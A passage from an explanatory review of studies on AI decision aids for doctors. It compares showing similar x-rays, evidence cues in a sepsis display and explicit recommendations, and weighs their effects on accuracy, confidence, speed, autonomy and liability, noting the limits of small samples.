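### Similar x-rays instead of a diagnosis

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) did withhold the aid's diagnosis in an experiment on spinal fractures, reported in *Never tell me the odds*. They studied what they call pro-hoc explanations, which an aid gives in place of advice. The aid showed x-rays of earlier patients whose diagnosis was known.

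Software that retrieves similar medical images existed before this study. Cabitza and colleagues mention SMILY, a search tool for images of tissue samples, as a prominent example. Earlier researchers mostly tried to improve the search or to let pathologists refine it. Cabitza and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors would diagnose better if similar images were the only help they had.

Sixteen orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents) each judged whether 18 spinal x-rays showed a fracture. After each answer, they saw three similar x-rays, each labelled with its diagnosis, and could change their answer. Two of the three had the same diagnosis the doctor had just given, and one had the opposite.

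Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the change was not significant (p = 0.53). Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five. The experiment also had no group that only looked at the x-rays again, and a second look alone may lead doctors to correct some mistakes.

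Doctors nevertheless liked the aid, rating it in the upper half of the usefulness scale for 62% of decisions. When their confidence changed, it rose about two-thirds of the time. Higher confidence is a doubtful benefit when accuracy barely changes, particularly if two of every three examples agree with what the doctor already thinks.

Residents found the similar x-rays more useful than specialists did, but no resident became more accurate, while 60% of the specialists did. Cabitza and colleagues suggest in their design advice that less experienced readers seemed to benefit more. Their own results show the opposite, though with six residents neither pattern is reliable.

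Similar cases can also mislead, as the weights for house prices could. For one patient whose fracture was hard to see on a plain x-ray, the closest matches were spines without fractures. Another patient had no fracture, but the closest match did. The doctors could at least compare the images themselves, which is easier than judging a number.

### Reading a recommendation into the evidence

Clinicians may find a recommendation in a display that doesn't give one. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in an earlier study built on the same sepsis model. The paper treats an AI display as a collection of "reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision. Its eight cues include unusual features of the patient, risk scores, how often doctors had given a treatment to similar patients, and a recommended plan.

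The researchers first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. Then 25 fellows, doctors training in critical care, thought aloud while treating four complex patients, using an AI display for three of the patients.

One display let fellows pick a treatment and see the risk of death among similar patients who had received it. It made no explicit recommendation, but one fellow who compared the figures for two treatments concluded that the AI was "suggesting" diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Fellows could also take figures on what earlier doctors had done as advice. Another fellow planned to give diuretics but, after seeing that "pretty much nobody did that", looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid.

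Simply naming a treatment influenced fellows too. One patient, Richard, had heart failure and increasing trouble breathing, possibly from too much fluid. Every display for his case mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. For decisions like this, an aid that lists options affects which treatments a doctor considers.

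Unusual features, which are shown without any treatment, worked differently. One display highlighted Deborah's history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw this spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. The model favoured giving her no fluids, so these four fellows had used its evidence to reach a different conclusion.

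This is the kind of independent reasoning that advocates of explanation-only aids hope for. However, Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure the quality of the decisions, and only five or six fellows saw each patient with each display. The researchers also saw no influence from a cue that listed how the patient resembled similar ones, and the fellows paid attention to what was odd about a case.

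Clinicians were more interested in help with decisions on which doctors differ, such as how much fluid to give, than with standard ones. For standard decisions, such as starting antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, they expected an aid only to confirm the guidelines. Some wanted to form their own impression before seeing what was unusual about a patient. Others lost patience when a display showed too few similar patients for them to compare the plan they had in mind, and one complained that it "never really provided an answer".

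### Time, effort and autonomy

Whether showing evidence slows people down depends on how much they have to read. Weights for house prices made little difference to speed, but Si and colleagues' participants took more than twice as long with source passages as with a written explanation. In an emergency, a doctor may skip the reading altogether. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before giving an answer than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. That is a good reason to show the answer early when time is short and the model is reliable.

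The gain in autonomy is harder to establish. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a synthesis of information to risk scores that could challenge their authority. Pilots in another study disagreed about whether recommendations were useful. But hiding the answer doesn't necessarily make people feel in charge. In the house-price experiment, the explanation-only group rated its aid lower for control than the other groups did. People probably need to understand the evidence and be able to question it before they feel the decision is theirs.

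Doctors have a more practical reason to want autonomy, because they, and not the AI, are responsible for the decision and liable for it. If a hospital records the AI's recommendation, a doctor who overrides it leaves evidence against herself. An aid that only presents evidence leaves less of a record against her, though a record that she ignored an abnormal value it flagged could be nearly as damaging. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that hospitals set clear rules on responsibility, which would help with either kind of aid.

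Doctors' stated preferences are also weak evidence of what they would use. The trauma team leaders ranked the displays after working alone on 12 simulated cases, whereas real trauma teams make these decisions together. In the simulation, they could ignore the AI without risking a lawsuit or an argument with a colleague.

Small samples also limit the comparison of accuracy, because recruiting doctors is slow and expensive. In the trauma experiment, the interval for the effect of adding recommendations to the synthesis runs from a slight loss to more than double the odds of a correct decision, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two displays are equally good. The sepsis experiment was much larger, but its designers planned it to detect odds ratios of about 1.8 or more, and a smaller benefit could still matter to patients. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming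 a gain as small as theirs would take about 6,000 decisions, or more than 330 orthopaedists reading 18 x-rays each.
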